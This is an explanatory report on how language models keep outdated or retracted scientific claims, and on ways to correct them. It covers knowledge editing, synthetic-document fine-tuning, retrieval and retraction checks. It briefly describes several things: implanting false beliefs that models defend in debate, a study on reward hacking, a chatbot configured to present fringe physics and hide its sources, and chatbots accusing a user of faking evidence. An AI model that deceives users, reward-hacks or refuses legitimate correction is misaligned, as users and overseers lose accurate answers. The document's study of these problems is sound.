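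Training preserved more of the old knowledge than prompting did, but prompting did better on new and future claims. The low preservation score for prompting comes mostly from the writing task, where Llama kept only 14.4% of its old claims. The prompt contained the newer paper even when the question was about the older one, so the model probably took its claim from the wrong paper. A system that fetched the new paper only when it was relevant might avoid much of this loss.

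Training also left the models confident in many wrong answers. After training on the new abstracts, OLMo judged 18.7% of the new claims correctly and was confidently wrong about 40.7%, more than twice as many.

Results varied a lot by field. When Llama was trained on abstracts and then questions, preservation in the judging task ranged from 72.0% in materials science to 91.8% in political science, and acquisition was lowest in medicine, at 15.4%. Preservation and projection were both worse in fields whose papers attract more citations (correlations of about −0.7). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge in those fields changes quickly, but ten fields is a small sample for that conclusion, and citation counts also depend on how many researchers a field has. A model specialised in materials science did only slightly better than Llama on new claims in that field, at 18.2% against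 15.5%.

These were small models by current standards. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights and used abstracts instead of full papers, so a developer with more resources could probably do better.

*ScienceMeter* also doesn't test whether a model gives up an old view. Its questions are about what a paper supports, and a paper can support a false claim, as Ptolemy's *Almagest* does with geocentrism. A model could score perfectly on all three measures and still recommend the outdated treatment, because it knew what both papers claimed but not which to believe. Preservation in this sense is still useful, since a corrected model should be able to say what people used to think.

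The next round of training can undo a correction. O'Neill and colleagues trained a small model on one invented fact and then on ten others. When they taught the later facts by repeating a fixed statement of each, the model could answer 8 to 9% of questions about the first fact. When they used varied restatements instead, it could answer 44 to 48%. The way they taught the first fact made no clear difference. So whether a correction lasts may depend on how the developer later teaches the model unrelated facts.

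### Editing chosen weights

Knowledge editing is meant to change one claim without otherwise changing the model. Methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit treat part of the network as a store of links between subjects and properties. They find the model's internal representation of a subject, such as the temperature for baking a cake, and change the weights so that this representation leads to a new value.

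*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have not properly defined what an edit should achieve. A rational person who learns something new also changes the beliefs that depend on it, by an amount that depends on the evidence and their other beliefs, and leaves unrelated beliefs alone. But an edit usually consists of one sentence, without a source, evidence or any indication of how certain it is.

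What should follow from an edit is often unclear. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which could mean that both are American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. Many scientific corrections are ambiguous in the same way. A retraction may show that the evidence for a drug is worthless without showing which drug is better, so an editor has no new claim to replace the old one.

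Even when the new fact is clear, it may not be clear how much related beliefs should change. If biologists discover that a new species is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. An edit can also change the probability a model assigns to a sentence without changing the confidence it expresses, or the reverse.

A deeper doubt is whether these methods make use of any ability to revise beliefs. Hase and colleagues note that models learn from fixed text, and nothing in that process requires them to work new information into what they already know. A few more steps of the same training need not make them do it. (They do cite some evidence that models learn more from sources that have proved informative, which would be a start.)

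To measure how far an edit falls short, they built an artificial world in which the right answer is known exactly. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and things, in which some properties make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on these sentences, edited it, and compared its probabilities with those of a program that applied Bayes' rule.

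An invented case shows the calculation. Suppose there is a 95% chance that someone studied at school A, where 10% of graduates become politicians, and a 5% chance that they studied at school B, where 70% do. The probability that this person is a politician is then:

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 13%

After an edit that makes school B 95% likely, it should be:

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 67%

After the edits, the model completed the edited sentence correctly every time. But when the edit should have changed the answer to a related question, such as the person's occupation, the model was right only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. In one example, the model accepted the edited sentence but not the statement that the sentence was true. It had been bad at that kind of logic before the edit too, so the editing method is only partly responsible. Hase and colleagues also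 say that a larger model might do better.

Their Bayesian program would be a poor standard for science because it counts every sentence as an independent observation, even if thousands of them rest on one study. If 10,000 sentences gave one of two possible answers, the program would need about 190,000 sentences giving the other before it gave that answer a 95% probability.

Later tests on general-purpose models found smaller failures, mostly because the questions covered consequences that follow with certainty. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli and Kouagou (2026) used rules from a database of facts to write questions whose answers an edit should change. Scores on these questions were up to 24% lower than on the edited facts, so a model can still state a correction and then reason from the old claim.

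An established test called RippleEdits checks several of these consequences separately. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. When asked what Prince's sibling does for a living, the model should give the new sibling's profession. It should also give the new sibling's name when the question uses Prince's full name or calls him the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answer about who his mother is should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) explains that the test also checks whether the model keeps other valid answers to the same question. For example, the new sibling should not replace any others Prince has.

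A scientific finding rarely fits into one link between a subject and a property. To use AlphaEdit, Slocum and colleagues had to break each claim into single sentences. Short sentences lost the context that connected them, and long ones gave the method an imprecise target. The edited models often learned one aspect of a claim but did not use it consistently, and adding more rewritten versions of each sentence didn't reliably help.

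### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Synthetic documents give the model many different texts that all take the new claim for granted. Slocum and colleagues worked as follows:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting detail and likely consequences.
2. Have a language model invent kinds of document, such as textbook chapters and news reports, and then ideas for each kind.
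3. Generate the documents, and have the model criticise and revise them once.
4. Mix them with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tune the model on the mixture.

They used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with one small commercial model and $16 with another, excluding training. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

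Variety in the training text mattered more than realism. A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well but used the claim much less in indirect reasoning. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' result with varied restatements. A developer who checks a correction only by asking about it directly could easily miss the difference.

The best of these implanted claims were hard to dislodge. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, the models accepted the claims only slightly less often. They also mostly kept the claims through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning also had little effect. A 32-billion-parameter model changed sides while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, even when asked to look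 for contradictions. If errors learned in ordinary training behave the same way, asking a model to think harder will not remove them.

The model adopted claims that contradict basic knowledge much less strongly, and probes could distinguish them from real knowledge. The probes detected none of the invented events from after the cutoff and only two of the five from before it. How strongly the model adopted a claim depended largely on the probability it had assigned the claim beforehand, which explained close to 60% of the differences between claims on most measures.

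This makes a deeply entrenched error harder to correct. For a model trained on geocentric astronomy, "the Earth moves" would be as implausible as an inverse-cube law of gravity is for a current model, because it would contradict physics and scripture as well as astronomy. The method works best when the training text gave the old view little support, which is also when correction is least needed.

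Slocum and colleagues ran their main tests on false claims, and true corrections might behave differently. A true claim should fit better with the rest of what the model has learned, which would make it easier to implant and easier for the model to defend. But Hase and colleagues cite earlier work that found it easier to insert falsehoods into models than to correct their mistakes. Researchers could settle this by using findings that overturned a consensus after a model's cutoff, but such cases are rare.

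Implanting a claim about what is acceptable may be harder than implanting a fact. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that portrayed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers hoped this would stop reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, but it did not.

The method can also affect what the model says about other topics. One model trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio mentioned it when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The researchers reduced this effect by mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and by starting each document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict.

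Damage to the model's general sense of what is true is more worrying. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, reports an experiment with two small Llama models. The author used a probe to compare the average probabilities the models gave to plainly true and plainly false statements. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was 0.88 before training and fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on an absurd claim, depending on which of three claims was used. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap at 0.88, but training on mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, so some of the damage may come from training on unusual text.

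Sutradhar and Roger also found that models fine-tuned on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, which included famous fictions such as Hogwarts and names the researchers had made up. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics did not change measurably. The problem was smaller in the model the researchers trained to accept any claim placed in its prompt. The documents in both studies were false, and nobody has shown that training on a true correction does the same harm. But a developer who relied on standard tests would not notice if it did.

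### A check-list for a corrected claim

Suppose a developer trains a model to accept that drug A prevents more strokes than drug B (both hypothetical), after years in which the literature favoured B. The developer should ask the questions below before and after the training, in fresh conversations and without the new trial in the context, since the model could otherwise read the answer there.

| What to check | Example | Sound result |
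|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | Ask which drug works better, ask whether B does, and use the drugs' brand names | The model favours A every time |
| Consequences | Ask for a hospital's order list, or for the effect of switching patients from B to A | The model assumes that A works better |
| Things that don't follow | Ask whether A is also cheaper | No change |
| Challenge without a reason | "I don't think that's right" | The model keeps its answer |
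| Challenge with a good reason | Describe a larger, better trial that favours B | The model changes its answer |
| History | Ask what doctors used to recommend | The model says B |
| Unrelated knowledge | Ask about other drugs, including some that don't exist | No change |

Tests of a corrected model can easily leave out challenges that give it a good reason to change its answer, because researchers who implant claims usually count any retreat as a failure. When the claim is a scientific correction, a model that never retreats is a problem, because if the new view also turns out to be wrong, the developer will have replaced one fixed error with another.

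The developer should repeat the whole list after every later round of training, including rounds unrelated to strokes. Checking only the probability the model gives to "A prevents more strokes than B" is not enough, because O'Neill and colleagues' model often gave facts it could no longer use a higher probability than it had before training. Such a test could show a successful correction while the model is recommending B.

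## Keeping answers right when findings are withdrawn or guidance changes

Most organisations that use a language model can't retrain it. When a finding in their field falls, they have to get correct answers out of a model that learned the old one. How often this happens depends on the age of the training text and on how quickly the field changes:

share of answers out of date = (years from cutoff to release + years in service) × share of claims overturned per year

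In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini dated 18 July 2024, with a training cutoff of 1 October 2023. Its newest training text was already nine and a half months old on the version date. If an operator used the model for two years from then, that text would be 2.8 years old.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) measures how often the verdicts of medical reviews change. It collects reviews of medical evidence by Cochrane, an international research organisation, from 2000 to the start of 2024, and labels each review's verdict on its question as supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them, about a third.

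The verdict changed for a third of the 1,535 questions, but over many years. The questions had 2,844 updates between them, so at least 18% of updates changed a verdict. Assuming updates come five years apart on average, about 3.6% of verdicts change each year.

Many of these changes are mild. The totals for old and new verdicts imply that 237 questions went from having too little evidence to having a verdict, and 160 went the other way. The remaining 115 switched between supported and refuted, or about 0.8% a year.

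| Point in service | Age of training text | Changed verdicts per 1,000 questions | Outright reversals per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9.5 months | about 30 | about 6 |
| After one year | 21.5 months | about 65 | about 14 |
| After two years | 33.5 months | about 100 | about 23 |

These figures are probably too high for medicine as a whole, because reviewers are more likely to update a review when new studies have appeared. Another 12,122 reviews had never been updated. An operator can get a better estimate of the rate by counting the recommendations that changed between the last two editions of the reference work the product relies on, then dividing by the years between them.

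The formula also leaves out the many changes from before the cutoff that the model never properly learned.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, anyone who opens the article will usually see a notice. But a model that learned the paper's findings in training may not connect them with the notice.

Thelwall and colleagues chose 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or under suspicion. They gave GPT-4o mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to judge the research's quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average score fell between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". Serious doubts about all but eight of the papers were public before the model's training cutoff, so the cutoff explains little of this.

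They then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. One claim was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The species was based on a single forged fossil, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model's answers were consistently doubtful for only five claims, all related to health, including three about COVID-19.

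Some of the positive answers may be right, because a retraction doesn't always undermine the finding. Fraud and serious mistakes do undermine it, but journals also retract papers for plagiarism, publishing the same work twice and ethical violations, such as a lack of consent.

A model that doesn't mention a retraction might still identify it when asked. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this by asking three open models, without internet access, about 161 well-known papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models called the papers "not retracted" in 82% to 88% of cases. When they did identify a retraction, the reason they gave was usually wrong.

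That test included about 34,000 sound papers, and the models wrongly reported a retraction in only about one answer in a thousand. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (2025) describes a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues in which false alarms were much more common. The researchers showed 21 chatbots a list of references that included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound ones, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by other people called J. Boldt.

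The difference may come from author names. Thelwall's models saw titles and abstracts without them, while Metze's chatbots saw full references and could judge by Boldt's reputation. Reputation is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but an operator can't use it to determine which papers to drop.

Products with search do better, but still not well enough. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers. The three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't get all five right for any paper. SciSpace's overviews included the retracted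 paper without a warning in eight of the 15 cases.

### Superseded medical guidance

Guidance usually goes out of date without any notice on the old version. In 2025, for example, the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to illustrate how a model may recommend the old treatment and also support it with evidence that was good enough under the earlier guideline, which makes the mistake harder for a doctor to spot.

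In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They traced successive versions of guidelines from the same organisations and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong ones and "I don't know".

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time, and the two other wrong options a combined 3% of the time. If it had guessed at random when it didn't know, it would have picked those two about twice as often as the outdated one. It picked the outdated one five times as often as the other two combined, so most of its substantive errors probably come from old text.

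The questions also named the guideline and its year. A patient who just asks what to take doesn't give the model those clues, so the 15% figure may be too low for ordinary use.

Accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text. Vladika and colleagues found direct signs of this in the public training data of the OLMo models, where older Cochrane reviews are mentioned more often than newer ones. A guideline published a year before the cutoff may therefore be nearly as unfamiliar to a model as one published after it.

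Vladika and colleagues also report that eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 changed questions. These rates are higher than GPT-5's 15% but are weaker evidence, because there were only three possible verdicts and a model guessing at random would have given the outdated one a third of the time.

### True events that a model rejects

A model can also deny that something has happened. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* wasn't out yet, two months after it had opened. The chatbot said the year was 2022 and kept saying so when the user corrected it. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3, which denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of faking his evidence. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and once he did, the model accepted the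 date.

Both mistakes begin when a model has the wrong date. If it treats 2024 as the current year, it will dismiss every report from 2025 as an error or a trick, however credible the source. Stating the current date in the instructions removes that reason for disbelief, but it doesn't establish that any given event took place, and a surprising true report can still look much like an invented one.

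Models can also be too ready to accept false reports of new findings. Collins, a sociologist of science, and his colleagues asked several models to write up a supposed new detection by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. It involved a neutron star with ten times the mass of the Sun, although neutron stars can't exceed about two and a half solar masses. Only one or two of the models noticed, though some of the others may have been following the instruction to write a paper rather than believing the report. An operator therefore can't fix a model's disbelief of real developments by telling it to trust users about recent events.

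### What search, dates and retraction databases repair

Retrieval works well when it delivers the right document and nothing else. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports a test of GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization (WHO) published new guidance on chronic hepatitis B in 2024. The researchers wrote five patient cases in which the new guidance called for different treatment from the old. Seven physicians judged the answers, and agreement with the new guidance rose from 51% when GPT-4 did not have the new document to 91% when it did. Five cases is a very small sample, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

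In that test, the researchers had already found the document. When Guan and colleagues gave models tools to search for themselves, the change in accuracy ranged from −3.15% to +14.14%. One likely problem is that old versions remain online. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, a test on neurology guidelines, lists cases where the search fetched older or contradictory sources and the model merged them with the current guideline. The merged answer may not match any guideline, past or present.

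Retrieval also brings in errors the model wouldn't have made. In a worst-case test, Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved text that stated a common misconception, and its accuracy fell to 15.0%. Whether search is worth this risk depends partly on the age of the model. Suppose, with invented rates, that search repairs 90% of out-of-date answers and spoils 2% of the others:

- **At release**, with 30 out-of-date answers per 1,000, search leaves 3 and adds about 19, for a total of 22.
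- **After two years**, with 100 out-of-date answers per 1,000, search leaves 10 and adds 18, for a total of 28.

Search barely helps the new model, but it removes nearly three-quarters of the old model's errors. An operator who tests search only at launch could wrongly decide to leave it out.

Dates on documents should help a model prefer the newer of two guidelines, but models handle dates poorly. When Guan and colleagues asked for the recommendation in an earlier version of a guideline, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what it was for the current version, and answers changed erratically from one year to the next. Chen and colleagues found that telling models to check retrieved text against established facts raised accuracy from 58.4% to 79.3% when the text contained a swapped name, but only from 68.8% to 70.0% when it contained an altered date, a difference that could be chance.

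It is safer for the operator to sort the versions before the model sees them. Guan and colleagues built 3,411 chains of guidelines, each containing one organisation's versions on one topic, by having a language model find the earlier versions that each guideline cites. An operator could use the same method to keep only the newest version in the ordinary search. The older versions should go in a separate collection for questions about past guidance, because doctors sometimes need to know what applied when they treated a patient.

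Retraction databases list individual papers. The best known is Retraction Watch's, which the publishing body Crossref distributes. Software can check every paper that a search returns against the database, then remove the retracted ones or attach their notices. Models probably respond to a notice they can see. When Thelwall and colleagues accidentally submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, the papers scored 1.01 and 1.13 on a scale where most papers scored above 3. In Thelwall's later test, the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases when a paper's title began with "RETRACTED:".

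The lookup needs some care:

- **Matching.** A journal may publish the retraction as a separate document with its own identifier, and databases spell titles differently. The software should compare both identifiers and titles.
- **Status.** An entry doesn't always mean a plain retraction. Of 219 papers that Thelwall and colleagues checked by hand, 144 had a retraction notice. Most of the others had a correction, a replacement or an expression of concern, and one journal had reinstated its paper.
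- **Reason.** If a journal withdrew a paper because the authors had published it twice, the other copy still supports the finding.

Even a perfect lookup misses claims that reach the user without a cited paper. One of the retracted findings was that green coffee extract reduces obesity. If someone asks whether green coffee helps with weight loss and the model answers from learned knowledge, there is no paper to look up. The operator can require a search before any medical answer, which at least produces papers to check. The check will still miss wrong findings that no journal has retracted.

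### Fringe physics in a custom chatbot

Operators can insert nonsense as easily as corrections. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, showed that this takes little effort. They used GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Custom GPT feature without altering the model's weights. The feature lets anyone upload documents and write standing instructions.

Two physicists picked ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant from viXra, a website for papers outside the scientific mainstream. The fine structure constant is a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, and nobody can yet derive it from theory. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject. The physicists instructed a chatbot to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references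 that would lead back to viXra.

The physicists then marked the answers out of ten, giving ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 and the altered versions zero or close to it. The altered version answered yes when asked whether a deeper law explains the fine structure constant, and it described its ten papers as "the literature". Its answer on gravitational waves was that LIGO had detected signals, but that they were not ripples in spacetime.

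The instructions gave the model no choice about using fringe papers, so the experiment doesn't show that a model prefers them when it has a choice. It does show that the model's training in physics offered no protection once someone had configured it this way.

Collins and colleagues also argue that lay readers couldn't have told the difference. They didn't test this on lay readers, but relied on the word of the three authors who aren't physicists. The claim is plausible for most readers, but the answers did contain clues. The answers presented the ten papers as explaining the same constant, though one paper's theory gives 136.85 for its inverse and another's gives 137.036. A reader could see without knowing any physics that both can't be right, but few people would compare figures across several long answers.

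The instruction to hide the references probably caused much of the harm. A reader who sees that every source comes from one website can look up that website. An operator who adds new findings to a model's context should therefore have the model give the name and date of the source for any claim that differs from the usual view.

### What experts say before they write it down

Scientists usually dismiss fringe papers in their own field without much deliberation. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Thorne argue that a language model can't learn this skill from text alone.

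One account describes scientific knowledge as moving from speech to writing. Specialists first discuss a new idea in small groups whose members know and trust one another. Most ideas are dropped at this stage. A few win support, and only then does a body of papers build up around them. Language models learn from writing, so they learn of every new consensus late and miss the conversations in which specialists decided what to ignore.

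One of their examples is an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built it from the circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the laser. This shortened a lead whose length turned out to matter. Nobody explained the reason in print until later.

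Collins had also once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked their detection method. They thought it was professionally written but decided not to pursue it. Among other reasons, they had never heard of the journal or the author, he had little record of achievement, the journal's papers mostly cited one another, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity.

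Most of those reasons leave written traces, however. Software can check an author's record and a journal's citations, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text. They doubt that physicists would accept this, since a statistical filter would also exclude every radical idea. But the physicists' own filter carries the same risk, as two of them acknowledged, one by mentioning the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein".

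Collins and Thorne go further and claim that models fail on any new kind of question that the written record doesn't discuss. That is too strong, given the open mathematical questions that AI systems have since solved. Their argument also matters less for the changes most operators face, because by the time an organisation revises its guideline, the specialists have finished talking and published the result. It matters most in the year or two before that, when a field is dividing and the papers don't yet show which side its members find convincing. An operator who needs to know at that stage should ask several specialists, preferably from groups that don't work together.

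### An official page on vaccines and autism

Official statements can also change when specialists haven't changed their minds. For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025, it revised the page, calling this "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, adding an asterisk and a note that attributed this to an agreement with a senator. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long promoted a link between vaccines and autism, said he had ordered the change himself.

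The argument on the page is a weak reason to change one's mind. No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so the same sentence would be true of any common food. The evidence was also much the same as before, and included a 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children that found no increased risk of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

The change could still count as evidence if the agency had been more likely to make it in a world where vaccines cause autism than in one where they don't. That is usually true when a committee of specialists revises a page after reviewing new studies. But an official who already believed in the link would probably have ordered the change either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Collins and Thorne would call this politicised science, meaning that outsiders overrule the expert community. Their historical example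 is Lysenkoism, the Soviet government's imposition of a false theory of heredity.

In April 2025, seven months before the change, they asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism. All 18 answered no. Several cited the CDC in support, and ChatGPT-4o listed the agency among the health bodies that affirm there is no link. The same reply in December would still have been right about vaccines but out of date about the CDC's position.

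The April answers can't show how chatbots responded to the change. Collins and Thorne planned to repeat the question over the following year or so, to see whether political intervention or a changed body of text would alter the replies. A good test would separate the two things that a user might want to know:

| Question | Sound answer after the change |
|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | No, with the studies as the reason |
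| What is the CDC's position? | The new wording, with its date and the fact that no new evidence prompted it |
| The CDC has changed its page, so is there a link after all? | No, with an explanation of why the page doesn't alter the evidence |

The tester should run the questions with search on and off. Search makes the second answer more accurate but could make the first one worse, because search products often favour government websites and models tend to give extra weight to what institutions say. An operator who has told a model to treat the CDC as authoritative on vaccines has the same problem as the users of the fringe-physics chatbot, though nobody intended it.

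### Deciding whether a change is a real revision

A person who knows the field should decide what a product does with each reported change. The following steps take an hour or two in most cases.

1. **Write down exactly what changed.** It may be the evidence, the view of most specialists, an official statement or a legal rule. A new legal limit replaces the old one on the day it takes effect, whatever the evidence.
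2. **Find out what prompted it.** Look for a new study, a reanalysis, a discovered error or a withdrawn approval. If the announcement cites none of these, ask who made the change and whether that person's view was known beforehand.
3. **Judge how strongly the new evidence counts.** Ask how much more likely it would be if the old view were false, and count several reports of one study as one.
4. **Check whether others moved for their own reasons.** A specialist society or a foreign agency that reviewed the evidence separately adds a good deal. One that merely copied the announcement adds almost nothing.
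5. **Decide what the model should say.** The choices are to replace the old answer, to present both views with their dates, or to report the change while keeping the old answer.
6. **Test the product.** Ask the question with and without a date, in several wordings, and then ask for something that depends on the answer, such as a treatment plan.
7. **Set a date to look again.** Three months is reasonable for a disputed finding, and a year for a settled one.

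Applied to some of the cases above, the steps lead to different actions.

| Change | What prompted it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| European urologists drop sacituzumab govitecan | The drug lost its US approval | Replace the old recommendation |
| A journal retracts the paper on the earliest cheetah | The fossil was a forgery | Drop the claim |
| A journal retracts a paper published twice | Duplicate publication | Keep the finding and cite the other copy |
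| The CDC rewrites its page on autism | An order from the health secretary | Report the new wording and keep the answer on vaccines |
| Ten viXra papers explain the fine structure constant | Proposals that specialists have not accepted | Keep the answer that nobody has explained it yet |

The second step can mislead. A politician may order a change that the evidence supports, and a respected committee may recommend one because it is fashionable. The third step is therefore to assess the evidence separately, and the operator should keep watching after the decision.

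If the operator accepted a change too soon, later documents supporting it will tend to trace back to the same announcement or data. Other laboratories will try to repeat the result and fail, and comparable bodies in other countries will review the evidence and keep their old position. If an official change is reversed once the official who made it leaves, it probably never reflected a change in the science.

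If the operator wrongly rejected a change, independent groups will keep reporting new results that support it, and defenders of the old view will need a different excuse for each. Specialists will stop citing the old guideline before anybody formally withdraws it. Users who work in the field will complain, giving reasons and references. These complaints may well be the first sign, but an operator who treats all disagreement as pressure to be resisted will miss them.

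Either mistake is easier to undo if the correction is in the model's context, because the operator can delete it the same day. The operator should also record which version of the correction was in use on which dates. If a wrong answer concerned a drug dose, the people who received it may need to be told.

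## What a model should say while the experts may be wrong, and how its answers affect the error

Operators can respond to a change once somebody announces it. During a period of error nobody has announced anything, and a model still has to answer questions. It can follow one of three policies:

- **Consensus only:** give the accepted view as the answer.
- **Consensus with confidence:** give the accepted view, say how sure specialists are of it, and say what evidence would overturn it.
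- **Own assessment:** weigh the evidence and give whichever view comes out ahead.

In 1600, a model following the consensus-only policy would have said that the Earth doesn't move. A model that also gave the level of confidence in that answer could have added that the planets' positions didn't settle the question, and that seeing Venus as a nearly full disc would count heavily against Ptolemy. Galileo saw this in 1610. A model giving its own assessment would, if it reasoned well, have agreed with the astronomers in 1600 and disagreed with anyone still defending Ptolemy in 1620.

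### What each policy costs

The best policy depends on how likely each side is to be right and on what a mistake costs. Suppose a model's own reading of the trials on some illness disagrees with the official guideline, and patients ask it what to take. All the numbers here are invented:

- A patient who follows a wrong guideline is ill for 10 extra days.
- A patient who follows the model's dissent when it is wrong is ill for 20 extra days, because doctors have less experience with that treatment.
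- A patient who hears the guideline together with its confidence asks a specialist, which costs half a day. The specialist spots a wrong guideline half the time, but also talks 2% of patients out of a right one, at a cost of 20 days each.

If p is the probability that the guideline is right and d is the probability that the dissent is right, the average number of days lost is:

- consensus only: 10(1 − p)
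- consensus with confidence: 0.5 + 5(1 − p) + 0.4p
- own assessment: 20(1 − d)

The two probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, since both views can be wrong, as Ptolemy's and Tycho's were. In the table, the chance that both are wrong is 2%.

| Guideline right | Dissent right | Consensus only | Consensus with confidence | Own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | **0.5** | 1.1 | 19.4 |
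| 70% | 28% | 3.0 | **2.3** | 14.4 |
| 40% | 58% | 6.0 | **3.7** | 8.4 |
| 10% | 88% | 9.0 | 5.0 | **2.4** |

Stating the consensus alone is best when the guideline is more than about 83% likely to be right, because the burden of extra checking then outweighs the benefit. In the third row, the model's dissent is more likely to be right than the guideline, yet acting on it is the worst of the three policies. The dissent has to be about 77% likely to be right before the model should give it as the answer. If a wrong dissent did no more harm than a wrong guideline, the threshold would be 62%.

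The consequences of following a model that disagrees with the experts differ a lot between users. A researcher looking for a project would lose perhaps a few weeks if the model was wrong, and could gain years if it was right. The same model could therefore reasonably give its own assessment to a researcher and the guideline to a patient.

The calculation's weak point is that the model usually has to supply the probabilities itself. Igoe and colleagues found that current models change their confidence too much when they read experimental results. If a model gives its dissents an 88% chance of being right but only 60% are, its own assessments will lose 8 days on average, compared with about 3.8 for the guideline with its confidence. Before letting a model answer this way, an operator should review a record of its past dissents, including those that proved wrong.

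### Whether following the experts helps

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather makes the case for consensus in *Consensus machines*, a November 2025 essay on Skeptical Science. Someone who distrusts vaccines can scroll through search results to a page that agrees with him, but a chatbot gives a single answer, which its training text and the human ratings used in later training both pull toward the mainstream. Hausfather's main example is Grok, the xAI model that people on X bring into their arguments. He finds it surprisingly accurate on climate change, vaccines and evolution, even though xAI has tried to tilt it toward its developers' politics. He hopes that chatbots will give a divided public some shared facts again.

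Hausfather worries that models will split along political lines and that people will choose the one that matches their views. He says xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and soon afterward Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". He takes some comfort from this, because a company that biases its model may make it unsuitable for ordinary business use.

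His evidence is mostly his own reading of exchanges on X, and the UNESCO and UCL study found that models often abandon climate facts when a user objects. But his argument is sound for the disputes he has in mind, in which the public disagrees with climate scientists. The scientists are very probably right in those disputes, so the first row of the table applies.

*Could an AI Have Suggested that the Earth Is Not at the Centre ...?*, a Naked Capitalism essay from the following month, describes almost the same mechanism, and its author dislikes the result. Like Felin and Holweg, he thinks a model trained on geocentric books would favour geocentrism. He adds that developers make this worse by tuning models to respect experts. In his view, Europe already had the data against geocentrism and lacked only someone willing to think differently.

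The history doesn't support that last claim very well. Copernicus did think differently, and for sixty years most astronomers had decent reasons not to follow him. Ptolemy's system fell when the telescope supplied new data. The essay is more convincing when it says that a model only challenges an accepted theory if somebody asks it to. A model can partly fix this by stating, without being asked, what would overturn the accepted view.

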